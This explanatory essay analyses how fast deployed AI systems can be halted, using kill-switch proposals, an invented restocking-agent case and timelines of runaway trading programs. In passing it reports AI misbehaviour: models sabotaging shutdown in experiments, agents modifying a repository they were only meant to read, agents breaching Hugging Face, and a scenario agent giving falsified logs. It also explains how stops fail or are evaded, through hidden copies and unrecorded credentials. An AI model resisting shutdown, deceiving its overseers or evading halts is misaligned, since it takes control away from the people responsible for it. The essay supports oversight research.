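# Measuring how fast a deployed AI system can be halted

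## What has to stop when an AI system is halted, and how is the time counted?

A deployed AI system does real work for people, such as answering customers, writing software or placing orders. Halting it means ending that work, which takes measurable time. The *stop time* runs from the system's first harmful action to its last action.

Few people had reason to measure how fast an AI system could be halted while these systems mostly produced text for a person to read. That changed with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision and directly use tools such as email, databases and payment accounts. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies have dealt with stopping dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) points out that a stop command issued seconds late may come after the harm. During 2026 American lawmakers made several proposals to require a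 *kill switch*, a control prepared in advance that halts a system, or cuts its access, in one action. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it remains unclear what such a switch would shut off. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in an interview for *What even is an AI kill switch?* that one big switch shuts off all the machines in a factory, but that for AI the idea is still more aspiration than reality. This is partly because an AI system's parts sit in different places and belong to different firms.

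### The parts of a deployed system

The core of an AI system is its model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produced, stored as a file. The weights do nothing until a computer loads them, and anyone who has a copy can load it. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce output, and inference servers are the machines with specialised chips that do this. Many copies of a popular model run at once, on many servers.

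Customers reach those servers by several routes. The developer usually has its own app and an API (application programming interface) through which other companies' software sends requests. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access to other firms' models, and their customers hold accounts with the cloud company, not the developer. Some developers also license weights to customers who run them privately, or publish them for anyone to download.

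The model only produces output. A separate program, the agent software, sends it the task, reads the output and carries out the actions specified in it. In Perez's example, the model outputs a request to send an email, but no email is sent until the program that holds the mail account acts on the request. To do this, the program needs *credentials*, the passwords, keys and tokens that other services accept as proof of permission. The agent software usually runs on servers operated by a different firm from the one serving the model.

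An agent may also have started jobs elsewhere, such as scheduled tasks, queued orders and programs launched on rented machines. Many of these need no further output from the model and will run to the end unless somebody finds and stops them.

Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent to restock its warehouse. One company trained the model, a cloud company serves it, the wholesaler runs the agent software, and a fourth firm hosts the ordering system that the agent logs in to. An instruction to "stop the AI" would mean something different to each of the four. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, treats this split as a structural difference from training, in that the developer who trains a model is not in general the deployer who serves it, and neither is the user who sends the queries.

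The split can leave the developer unable to halt the system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model's weights, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the result on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so even a perfect kill switch at the developer's headquarters would have no effect.

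### The levels at which someone can intervene

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible controls by level, from the physical hardware up to the software and communication links through which a system acts. Each level has one or more owners, the parties with technical control, who may not be the developer. Each level also allows narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator can block a single address or disconnect many, and an action in a data centre can affect anything from one chip to the whole building.

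Perez and Colgan and colleagues have both drawn up lists of who holds the controls and of how a stop can fail. Together with the CSET distinction between narrow and broad actions, and filled out where they are silent, they give roughly this picture:

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Suspend one user or agent | Close a whole company's account | Whoever provides the access: developer, cloud platform or deployer | The same user's accounts elsewhere |
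| API | Refuse one customer's requests | Refuse all requests | Model provider | Agent software, with tool calls already issued |
| Credential | Cancel one agent's key | Cancel a key that many programs share | Deployer, cloud provider or the service that issued it | Access through keys nobody has recorded |
| Network | Block one address | Disconnect a whole site | Cloud or data-centre operator; internet carriers | Traffic over any path they missed |
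| Server | Shut down one agent's machine | Shut down every machine serving the model | Deployer or cloud operator for the agent; model provider for the model | A copy that starts again elsewhere |
| Data centre | Disconnect one chip | Cut power to the building | Data-centre operator; electricity utility | The site itself, on backup power; copies at other sites |

Cutting power can fail to halt a system, even though it looks like the surest of these methods. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Serving a model also takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run a given system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. Colgan and colleagues put cutting power last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

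Halting one known machine poses almost no problem. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall, though he thought doing the same on a global scale almost impossible. Some proposals would make large-scale halts easier by building the control into the hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches and limits on the links between chips among the controls that data centres could install. In the same interview with Hall, Nitzberg suggested that every chip should need a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none came. This design, which is still only a suggestion, would limit how long a chip could run after the messages end to about a minute, without requiring a stop command to get through.

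With today's controls, an operator usually has to intervene at more than one level. Perez observes that when an agent loses access to one tool, its software may try again, pick a different tool or find another way to finish the job. The program keeps running if the operator only stops the model from answering, and other callers can still use the model after the program's server is shut down. An incident in July 2026 revealed another place to intervene, which Perez's list of six sites had left out. OpenAI agents under test had communicated through a shared software repository that they were meant to read but not modify.

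The right level also depends on the incident. For a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest address filtering, API restrictions or a block on the agent software the customer uses. Stopping an agent that has left its contained environment without the deployer's knowledge may take several broader measures at once, with more coordination and more collateral damage.

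Operators sometimes have to stop more than they want to. According to Jetstream, a company that sells controls for AI agents, this usually happens because several agents share one credential, so cancelling it to stop a misbehaving agent also cuts off every other workflow that uses it. Anthropic had a similar problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

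### Degrees of stopping

People use "stop" to mean at least four different results. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, is a useful guide to them because it would require large developers to maintain several separate capabilities and would have officials consider a graduated scale of measures.

*Throttling* slows a system down by lowering the rate of inference, limiting user access or giving the model less computing power. The system still acts, but less often, so throttling reduces the harm done per minute but does not end the stop time.

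*Suspending one user or agent* stops only that user's or agent's activity. Such suspensions are routine. For example, Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

*Withdrawing a model* closes it to all customers. Requests through the app and the API fail, and a *fallback*, which is a simpler or older service, may take over. The bill mentions switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the same technology. The weights remain on the developer's disks, and the developer may still be running them internally. A customer with a private copy may not notice any change.

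*Ending every running copy* is the hardest result to achieve because it requires a complete list of the copies. If a developer has published the weights, no such list exists and nobody can carry out the order.

The bill lists "stop inference" and "shut down" as separate capabilities but defines neither, so a developer and an official could disagree about whether an order had succeeded. Without definitions, halting times are also not comparable. If one company suspends a single agent in five seconds and another withdraws a model in ninety minutes, the times do not show which company is faster, because they measure different actions.

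An operator's ability to stop a system is separate from the system's willingness to be stopped. Researchers call that willingness *corrigibility* and study it partly by testing whether models sabotage a shutdown command. Some do in staged experiments. But a model's output has no effect until the agent software executes it, and Perez notes that this software is conventional, so cancelling a credential or severing a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which proposes a benchmark for kill switches that act from outside, similarly treats the ability to halt a running process as a property of the environment and not of the process. The system's conduct does affect the operator's ability to stop it when an agent has used its permissions to open accounts or start copies that the operator does not know about, because the operator then has an incomplete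 list of what to shut down. Reported cases of resistance are still rare. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and found resistance to interruption in two incidents. In roughly 80 per cent of the incidents, nobody stopped the system, although a database of things that went wrong will tend to miss successful stops.

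### Four intervals

Stop time is easiest to study in pieces, because different people and different equipment account for each piece.

*Detection time* runs from the first harmful action to the first alert that reaches a person or an automatic control able to act on it. An alert in a mailbox that nobody reads at night does not count.

*Decision time* runs from that alert to the order to stop, and includes any time spent gathering the information needed to give the order. Feldgoise and colleagues list the questions that whoever issues a shutdown order may have to answer: where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive measure that will halt it, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. An operator who has never considered these questions before will spend part of the decision time looking for contact details. A default rule can limit decision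 time. Axios reports that responders at OpenAI must pause the suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

*Execution time* runs from the order until the last targeted component stops acting. *Verification time* runs from then until the operator has evidence that nothing is still running. That evidence should come from a source the system cannot write to. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the agent gives its operator falsified logs for weeks, and the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the company would confirm that it has carried out the order, and the government would then check by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review.

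If the order names everything that needs to stop, the arithmetic is simple:

stop time = detection time + decision time + execution time

Verification comes afterwards and does not lengthen the stop time, but until it is over nobody knows what the stop time was.

If the order leaves something out, the sum will be too low, because another component can keep running after the last targeted one stops. Two further measures address this. *Coverage* is the share of running copies, access routes and credentials that a stop order reaches. *Residual activity* is what the system, or work it has started, continues to do after the order. Perez usefully distinguishes pending actions, which continue after the order, from completed changes, which remain. An operator who acts quickly enough can still cancel a queued payment, but no stop at any level can recall a message that has arrived, which needs an apology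 or a correction.

### An afternoon at the wholesaler

The invented furniture company runs four copies of its restocking agent. Three reach the model through the company's gateway, a server that relays all their requests. The fourth, left over from another team's trial, reaches the same model directly through a separate cloud account. All four write their orders into a queue, and a scheduler sends the queued orders to suppliers in batches.

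| Clock time | Event | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | After a misread stock file, a first order leaves for a hundred times the right quantity | |
| 14:26:00 | A spending alert reaches the engineer on call | Detection: 26 minutes |
| 14:45:00 | After the engineer has read the logs and made three calls, the purchasing director orders a halt to all automated ordering | Decision: 19 minutes |
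| 14:45:02 | The gateway refuses all requests to the model, and three copies of the agent stop | |
| 14:56:00 | The engineer sees orders still leaving and tells the scheduler to drop everything the three copies had queued | |
| 15:06:00 | The other team disables its cloud account, but the fourth copy holds an access token that is still valid | |
| 15:10:00 | The token expires just after the fourth copy's last order has left | Execution: 25 minutes |
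| 15:32:00 | The engineer finishes checking suppliers' own records and finds no later orders | Verification: 22 minutes |

The control did its work in two seconds. The stop took 70 minutes, and the company needed 92 to be sure of it.

Coverage explains most of the difference between two seconds and 25 minutes. The gateway block reached three of the four running copies, one of the two routes to the model, and one of the three kinds of credential (the gateway key, but not the cloud account or the login to the ordering system). Coverage is 75, 50 or 33 per cent, depending on whether one counts copies, routes or credentials, and a company that quoted only the 75 would leave out the most important information. At 14:45 the engineer could have cut off the scheduler and all four copies together by cancelling the login to the ordering system, but the purchasing staff work under the same login and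 nobody wanted to send them home for the afternoon.

The same events yield very different figures as the start and end points move:

| Clock starts when | Clock stops when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway receives the command | The gateway refuses requests | 2 seconds |
| The director gives the order | The last wrong order leaves | 25 minutes |
| The alert reaches the engineer | The last wrong order leaves | 44 minutes |
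| The first wrong order leaves | The last wrong order leaves | 70 minutes |
| The first wrong order leaves | The engineer has evidence that ordering has ended | 92 minutes |

All five figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. The two-second figure is useful mainly to whoever maintains the gateway. A faster gateway would not have shortened the 70 minutes, because the last wrong order came from the copy that did not use it. A spending alert at 14:05 would have let the engineer start 21 minutes sooner.

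It isn't always clear when to start or stop the clock. People often identify the first harmful action only afterwards, and investigators may disagree about which it was. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The detection time for that alert would be negative if the breach counts as the first harmful action, but it could be positive if the clock starts at an earlier act, such as the agents' first unauthorised message to one another.

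When the clock stops depends on whose actions count as the system's own, so a stop time means little without a convention for deciding this. One reasonable convention counts the orders that the wholesaler's scheduler sends without any new output from the model, because no person decides on those orders afresh. It excludes the supplier's lorry that leaves the next morning, because people at the supplier chose to load it. That delivery is part of the damage, which the wholesaler may still be dealing with days later.

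Vendors tend to quote figures from the top row of the table. Jetstream advertises that after an administrator clicks its kill switch, the agent "stops in seconds" while every other agent's work continues. Unleash, which sells software for turning product features on and off, promises that customers can roll back a change instantly by flipping a flag. Both claims may well be accurate, but they count time only from the click, after someone has noticed the problem and decided what to do. They stop counting when the vendor's own control takes effect, regardless of any other routes, copies or queued jobs. Unleash tells readers that its product does not address the kind of sandbox escape that OpenAI suffered.

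Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, as Perez describes it, has developers state a more demanding figure, the time a rollback or the switching-off of a feature takes to reach all endpoints. Because this figure covers every endpoint, it is much closer to a true execution time. But the count still starts when the order to halt is given, and in the wholesaler's case 45 of the 70 minutes had passed by then.

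## How long did it take to stop runaway trading programs?

The wholesaler is invented, but real stop times are available from the stock market. Brokers let programs send orders without a person approving each one, exchanges record when the orders arrive, and regulators sometimes publish a detailed account after a failure. Four incidents have public timelines precise enough to divide into intervals: Knight Capital in 2012, Everbright Securities in 2013, and Citigroup's London broker in 2021 and again in 2022.

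Runaway trading programs should have been easier to stop than AI agents because they were much simpler. They followed fixed rules, sent orders over connections the firm controlled, and could not try another tool when somebody blocked one. But they were also faster than most agents, sending hundreds or thousands of orders a second, so a minute's delay could do more damage.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

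Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main public record is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

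The program was a router called SMARS, which ran on eight servers. It divided large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the servers so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers, and the new code was supposed to replace it. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

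Power Peg also no longer stopped when a parent order was full. It had originally done so by counting the shares it traded, but Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested the old function. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg therefore kept sending child orders indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router. The 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

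Knight had a chance to catch the fault before it did any harm. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that included trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where this one came from.

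Knight's technology team then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders with the flag then triggered Power Peg on those seven servers too. Rolling back to an earlier version is a standard remedy for a faulty release, but it is safe only if the operator knows that the earlier version does not have the fault.

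Detection took almost none of the 45 minutes, because senior people saw the position at the open. They saw a symptom and not its cause, but this still counts as detection because an alert only has to reach someone able to act. Decision and execution together therefore took nearly all of the 45 minutes. The SEC gives no clock time for the failed repair or for any order to stop, and does not describe how Knight finally cut the router off, so how long each took is unknown.

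Most of the time Knight took to stop the router was probably decision time. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Time spent attempting repairs also counts as decision time, because ordering a repair is different from ordering a stop. The public record does not include how long verification took.

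An automatic stop tied to the account's existing $2 million limit would have been far quicker. Knight accumulated about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, and even at a hundredth of that rate it would have taken less than a minute and a half.

### What each minute cost Knight

The simplest estimate spreads the loss evenly over the 45 minutes:

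average loss = $460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

loss if stopped after 5 minutes = 5 × $10.2 million ≈ $51 million

saving = $460 million − $51 million ≈ $409 million

The average comes to about $170,000 a second. It is a useful order of magnitude, but the true rate cannot have been constant.

One reason is that the failed repair spread the fault from one server to as many as eight. Suppose, for illustration, that the repair came 20 minutes in and that each affected server caused equal losses per minute. The fault would then have run for 20 server-minutes before the repair and 200 after it. The first five minutes would account for 5 of the 220 server-minutes, or about $10 million of the loss instead of $51 million.

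Knight's own trading also moved prices against it, so later purchases cost more than earlier ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made more than half of all the trades. In a simple model, Knight buys at a steady pace, the price rises in proportion to the number of shares it has bought so far, and the price falls all the way back afterwards. The number of shares and the average overpayment per share both grow in proportion to time, so the loss grows with the square of the time. In this model, a stop at five minutes instead of 45 would have cost (5 ÷ 45)², or one eighty-first, of the full loss, which is less than $6 million.

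Both effects suggest that the even-rate estimate understates what a five-minute stop would have saved, but both models are rough. According to the SEC, Knight had received the 212 orders before the market opened, so the faulty server may have been busy from the first second.

A more basic problem with the figure of $10 million a minute is that Knight's loss depended on the prices at which it could get rid of its unwanted positions. When the router stopped, the firm owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it did not own and would have to buy back. The $460 million loss was about 7 per cent of those positions. Stopping the router kept the positions from growing, but somebody still had to deal with the trades already made, as with the wholesaler's delivered orders.

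### Citigroup's basket order, 2 May 2022

In the next case, the program worked as designed, but the instruction it received was wrong by a factor of more than 7,000. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and fined the firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives several of the times to the second. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds some details about the same morning.

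A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another. The trader typed 58 million into the box for quantity instead of the box for value. The order system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, and built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion. The trader checked one field on the screen, which should have shown that value. But the price feed for the field was down and the system had substituted a price of minus one, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on.

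A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader overrode all the others without reading to the end of the list. What happened to the $444 billion after that depended on the firm's automatic controls:

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | $248 billion |
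| Rejected by the trading system (missing data, closed markets) | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls once trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |
| Still waiting when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's controls caught a great deal but still let through an order more than 3,000 times the intended size. Unlike Knight's router, the algorithm that received the order was designed to spread its selling over the whole day in line with normal trading volumes, so it had sold less than 1 per cent of the order when the trader cancelled. This slow pace limited Citigroup's loss to $48 million, or about $3.5 million for each minute of selling.

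The notices allow a fairly close reconstruction of the timing:

| Clock time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56:40 | The algorithm starts work; within six seconds, 284 alerts about very large orders appear on a monitoring screen |
| 09:07 | The trader opens a risk report and sees a large, growing short position in European shares |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order "after several attempts" |
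| 09:31 | A separate monitoring team emails the desk responsible for the alerts |

The trader cancelled the order 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the algorithm started. The detection time depends on whether the 284 alerts count as detection. It was a bank holiday in Britain, and the team that normally watched the screen showing the alerts was on leave, having handed over monitoring at 08:48 to a desk that usually looked after external clients. That desk did not escalate the alerts. As share prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why, although the explanation was on their own monitoring screen. They learned that the order was Citigroup's only after the trader had cancelled it.

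It makes more sense to count the problem as detected when someone who could stop the order learned of it, which was at 09:07. Detection then took between ten and eleven and a half minutes, and decision and execution together took between two and a half and three and a half. The regulators give the time of the trader's discovery only to the minute, and neither says when the trader first tried to cancel. But the trader needed no one's permission and made several attempts, which suggests that execution took up a noticeable part of the time after the discovery. If an alert instead counts as detection as soon as it appears on a staffed screen, detection took seconds, and the desk's failure to respond took up most of the 14 minutes.

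The trader discovered the problem partly by luck. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, he or she had opened the risk report to check that a junior colleague had booked a different trade correctly. Without that check, the next warning might have been the email at 09:31. Nobody answered that email, and the team that sent it followed up four hours later. The team had greatly underestimated the size of the problem because its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders.

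An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, well before the trader noticed anything, so a faster response would have spared the market only if it had come within those minutes. A limit on the total value of a basket would have worked better, because it would have rejected the order before any selling began. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since 2013. The London desk added one of $4 billion eleven days after the incident.

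### A loop at Citigroup, May 2021

The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes an earlier incident at Citigroup that resembles Knight's more closely. In May 2021 a client sent the firm an order for a single stock, and the firm's router began generating duplicate child orders at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour at 14:27. An IT support team asked a trading desk for approval and then cancelled the parent order, which ended all the child orders at once. By 14:45 the team had finished, and the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders.

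The regulator does not say when the loop began, but the number of orders gives a good estimate. At 600 a second, 1,066,493 orders take about 1,780 seconds, or half an hour. If the loop ended at 14:45, it started at about 14:15. It would then have run for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it, and for another 18 while the news reached Citigroup, the support team got its approval and somebody cancelled the order. If the cancellation came before 14:45, detection took longer and the time from detection to cancellation was shorter, since the total is still half an hour.

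Citigroup's own monitoring raised no alarm, and it took someone outside the firm to notice the problem. A few months earlier, the business had asked to remove some redundant risk checks. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. The monitoring staff relied on notifications from the duplicate-order check, so the same change disabled both the controls that could have stopped the orders and the alerts that staff depended on.

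This case also distinguishes carrying out a halt from deciding on it more clearly than Knight's does. One cancellation was enough, and the team that could make it was already dealing with the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not say when approval was requested, so it is unclear how much of the last 18 minutes was spent waiting for an answer.

### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

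Everbright Securities, one of China's largest brokerages, had the shortest stop time of the four, but it was still far too long. One of its trading desks was using a program to exploit small price differences between shares and the funds that hold them. According to Everbright's own report, which appears in Zhang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a Chinese university teaching case on internal control, a fault in the program produced 26,082 unintended orders in the two seconds after 11:05:08. Because of a second fault, the orders went straight to the exchange without being checked against the available funds. In total, Everbright tried to buy 23.4 billion yuan of shares and bought 7.27 billion, about 90 times the trader's limit of 80 million yuan for the day.

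The Shanghai Stock Exchange gives its timeline in *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*. Its surveillance staff traced the buying to Everbright at 11:06 and phoned the firm's managers at 11:07, but the managers either were out of the office or did not know enough to explain. Everbright reported that its trader also noticed the abnormal sums at 11:07, cancelled the outstanding orders in bulk and shut down the part of the program that was generating them. Detection therefore took about two minutes, and decision and execution seem to have taken very little longer.

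Press accounts describe a less orderly stop. Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) reports that staff disconnected the machines. *Attack of the Trading Machines* (2013), a post on the blog Investing in Chinese Stocks, quotes an unnamed source who said that new orders kept coming and that traders pulled out both the internet cable and the power cord. If so, the software control had failed and staff had to improvise. But the exchange places the orders between 11:05 and 11:07, so any unplugging probably added little to the stop time.

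A response within two minutes would have been excellent at Knight, but it made much less difference at Everbright. The firm says its program produced all the unintended orders within two seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene before they were sent. Cancelling could only stop orders that had not yet been executed, and within about two minutes the Shanghai index had risen by 5.96 per cent.

Like Knight, Everbright now held shares it had never meant to own. The exchange let the trades stand because each order had complied with its rules on price and size, and Chinese law did not allow it to reverse trades made under those rules. The firm started selling index futures, which would earn it money if share prices fell, and had sold 7,130 contracts by the end of the day. It also turned nearly 1.9 billion yuan of the shares into fund units and sold those. But it did not tell the public what had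 happened until 14:19, more than three hours after the orders.

China's securities regulator ruled that Everbright's selling that afternoon was insider trading, because the firm knew what had caused the price jump and other investors did not. The selling took place after the program had stopped. The regulator banned four executives from the securities market for life, confiscated the gains and imposed a fine. The confiscated gains and the fine totalled 523 million yuan, more than twice the firm's first estimate of its trading loss, which China Daily (2013) reported as 194 million yuan.

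### Which interval took longest?

With the times side by side, the dominant interval differs from case to case:

| Incident | Stop time | Detection | Decision and execution | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Close to zero | About 45 minutes | Decision, probably |
| Everbright, 2013 | About 2 minutes | About 2 minutes | Very short, by the firm's account | Detection |
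| Citigroup, May 2021 | About 30 minutes | At least 12 minutes | At most 18 minutes | Uncertain |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | 13 minutes 50 seconds | 10 to 11½ minutes | 2½ to 3½ minutes | Detection |

Four incidents are too few for a meaningful average, and they are a biased sample because regulators rarely write up faults that were stopped within seconds. The times in the table also depend on what counts as detection. If an alert counts when it appears on a monitored screen but nobody acts on it, most of Citigroup's 14 minutes in 2022 belong in the decision column.

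None of this evidence suggests that a slow control was the main cause of delay, although Knight's execution time is unknown and Citigroup's trader needed several attempts. A faster cancel button would have saved Citigroup at most three and a half minutes in 2022. Knight's staff saw the trouble at once but needed a rule to disconnect before looking for the cause. Citigroup needed somebody to read the alerts on its screen in 2022, and in 2021 it needed an alarm that did not depend on the control that had failed. At Everbright, the orders left within two seconds, so only an automatic limit on outgoing orders could have acted in time.

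## What do market kill switches do, and how are they tested?

Five controls can stop a faulty trading program. The earliest is an automatic limit on outgoing orders, and the others are cancel-on-disconnect, the firm's own kill function, the exchange's kill switch and a pause in the whole market. A control can refuse an order before it reaches the exchange or cancel it while it waits in the *order book*, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell. Once another participant's order matches it, the order becomes a trade, and cancelling it has no effect.

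### Limits before an order leaves the firm

Some American brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's checks. The SEC adopted a rule in November 2010 to end this "naked" access, according to its guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold, along with apparent duplicates and orders of an implausible price or size. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over the financial limits, so a customer cannot raise its own. The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed in 2012, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

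The EU's equivalent for algorithmic trading firms is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system switches off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

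A limit is of little use if a trader can click past it, as Citigroup's trader did with many of the warnings in 2022. For this reason, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) distinguishes *hard blocks* from *soft blocks* in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under the briefing, a limit does not count as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, or avoid it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which a trader may dismiss, preferably only after typing something in again. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too.

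ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order. A loop like Knight's can consist of orders that each look normal, so a limit on single orders may never catch it.

Pre-trade limits leave almost no delay to measure, because they refuse an order before it can do harm, and no one has to notice it or decide anything. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms trading with their own money. Many of them ran these checks on an internal server, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm's gateway. The exchange then applies its own limits on price, value and volume. Harmful orders that fall within all these limits still go through.

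### Cancelling orders that are already waiting

With *cancel-on-disconnect*, the exchange cancels a firm's waiting orders when it loses the connection to the firm's computer. Like the chips Nitzberg suggested, it is triggered by the loss of a signal. This protects a firm whose system has crashed and can't withdraw its orders as prices move. It also makes pulling out the network cable, as Everbright's staff reportedly did, a more complete stop, because the exchange cancels the orders already waiting. But a runaway program may well stay connected, in which case cancel-on-disconnect does nothing.

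The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) sets separate rules for exchanges and other trading venues in the EU. Before a firm connects a new or substantially changed system, it must pass the venue's conformance test, which must cover cancel-on-disconnect among other functions. The regulation does not limit how long the cancellation may take.

Under the European Commission's regulation for firms, a firm must also have its own *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel "immediately" any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. The firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel the orders from one source without cancelling the rest. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with somebody who does. This should shorten decision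 time, because nobody has to find out during an incident who holds the control.

Cancelling a program's orders does not stop the program, which can send new ones a moment later. The regulation therefore has a separate article on business continuity, which requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market. They also need a plan for managing the remaining positions. A firm could satisfy the kill-function article and still take a long time to stop the program if its staff kept cancelling orders while looking for the program that was sending them.

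A trading venue must be able to suspend a firm's or a single trader's access, on its own initiative or at the request of the firm, the regulator, or the clearing member, which guarantees the firm's trades. Suspension blocks new orders, while the venue's kill function removes those already in the order book. The regulation provides for using the kill function when a firm asks because it is technically unable to delete its own orders, when the book contains erroneous duplicates, and after a suspension. The provision on duplicates covers faults like the 2021 loop at Citigroup.

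An exchange's kill switch works only on that exchange. A router that sends orders to several venues, as Knight's did, would have to be stopped at each venue or at the firm. The regulation requires venues to publish their policies on suspension and the kill function, including the timing of cancellations, but does not set that timing.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released joint findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). The best-known trading halt that day was in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago exchange CME.

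*Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, FOW's trade-press account of the findings, reports that a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. In that time, all investors selling to reduce their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000, while investors on the other side bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

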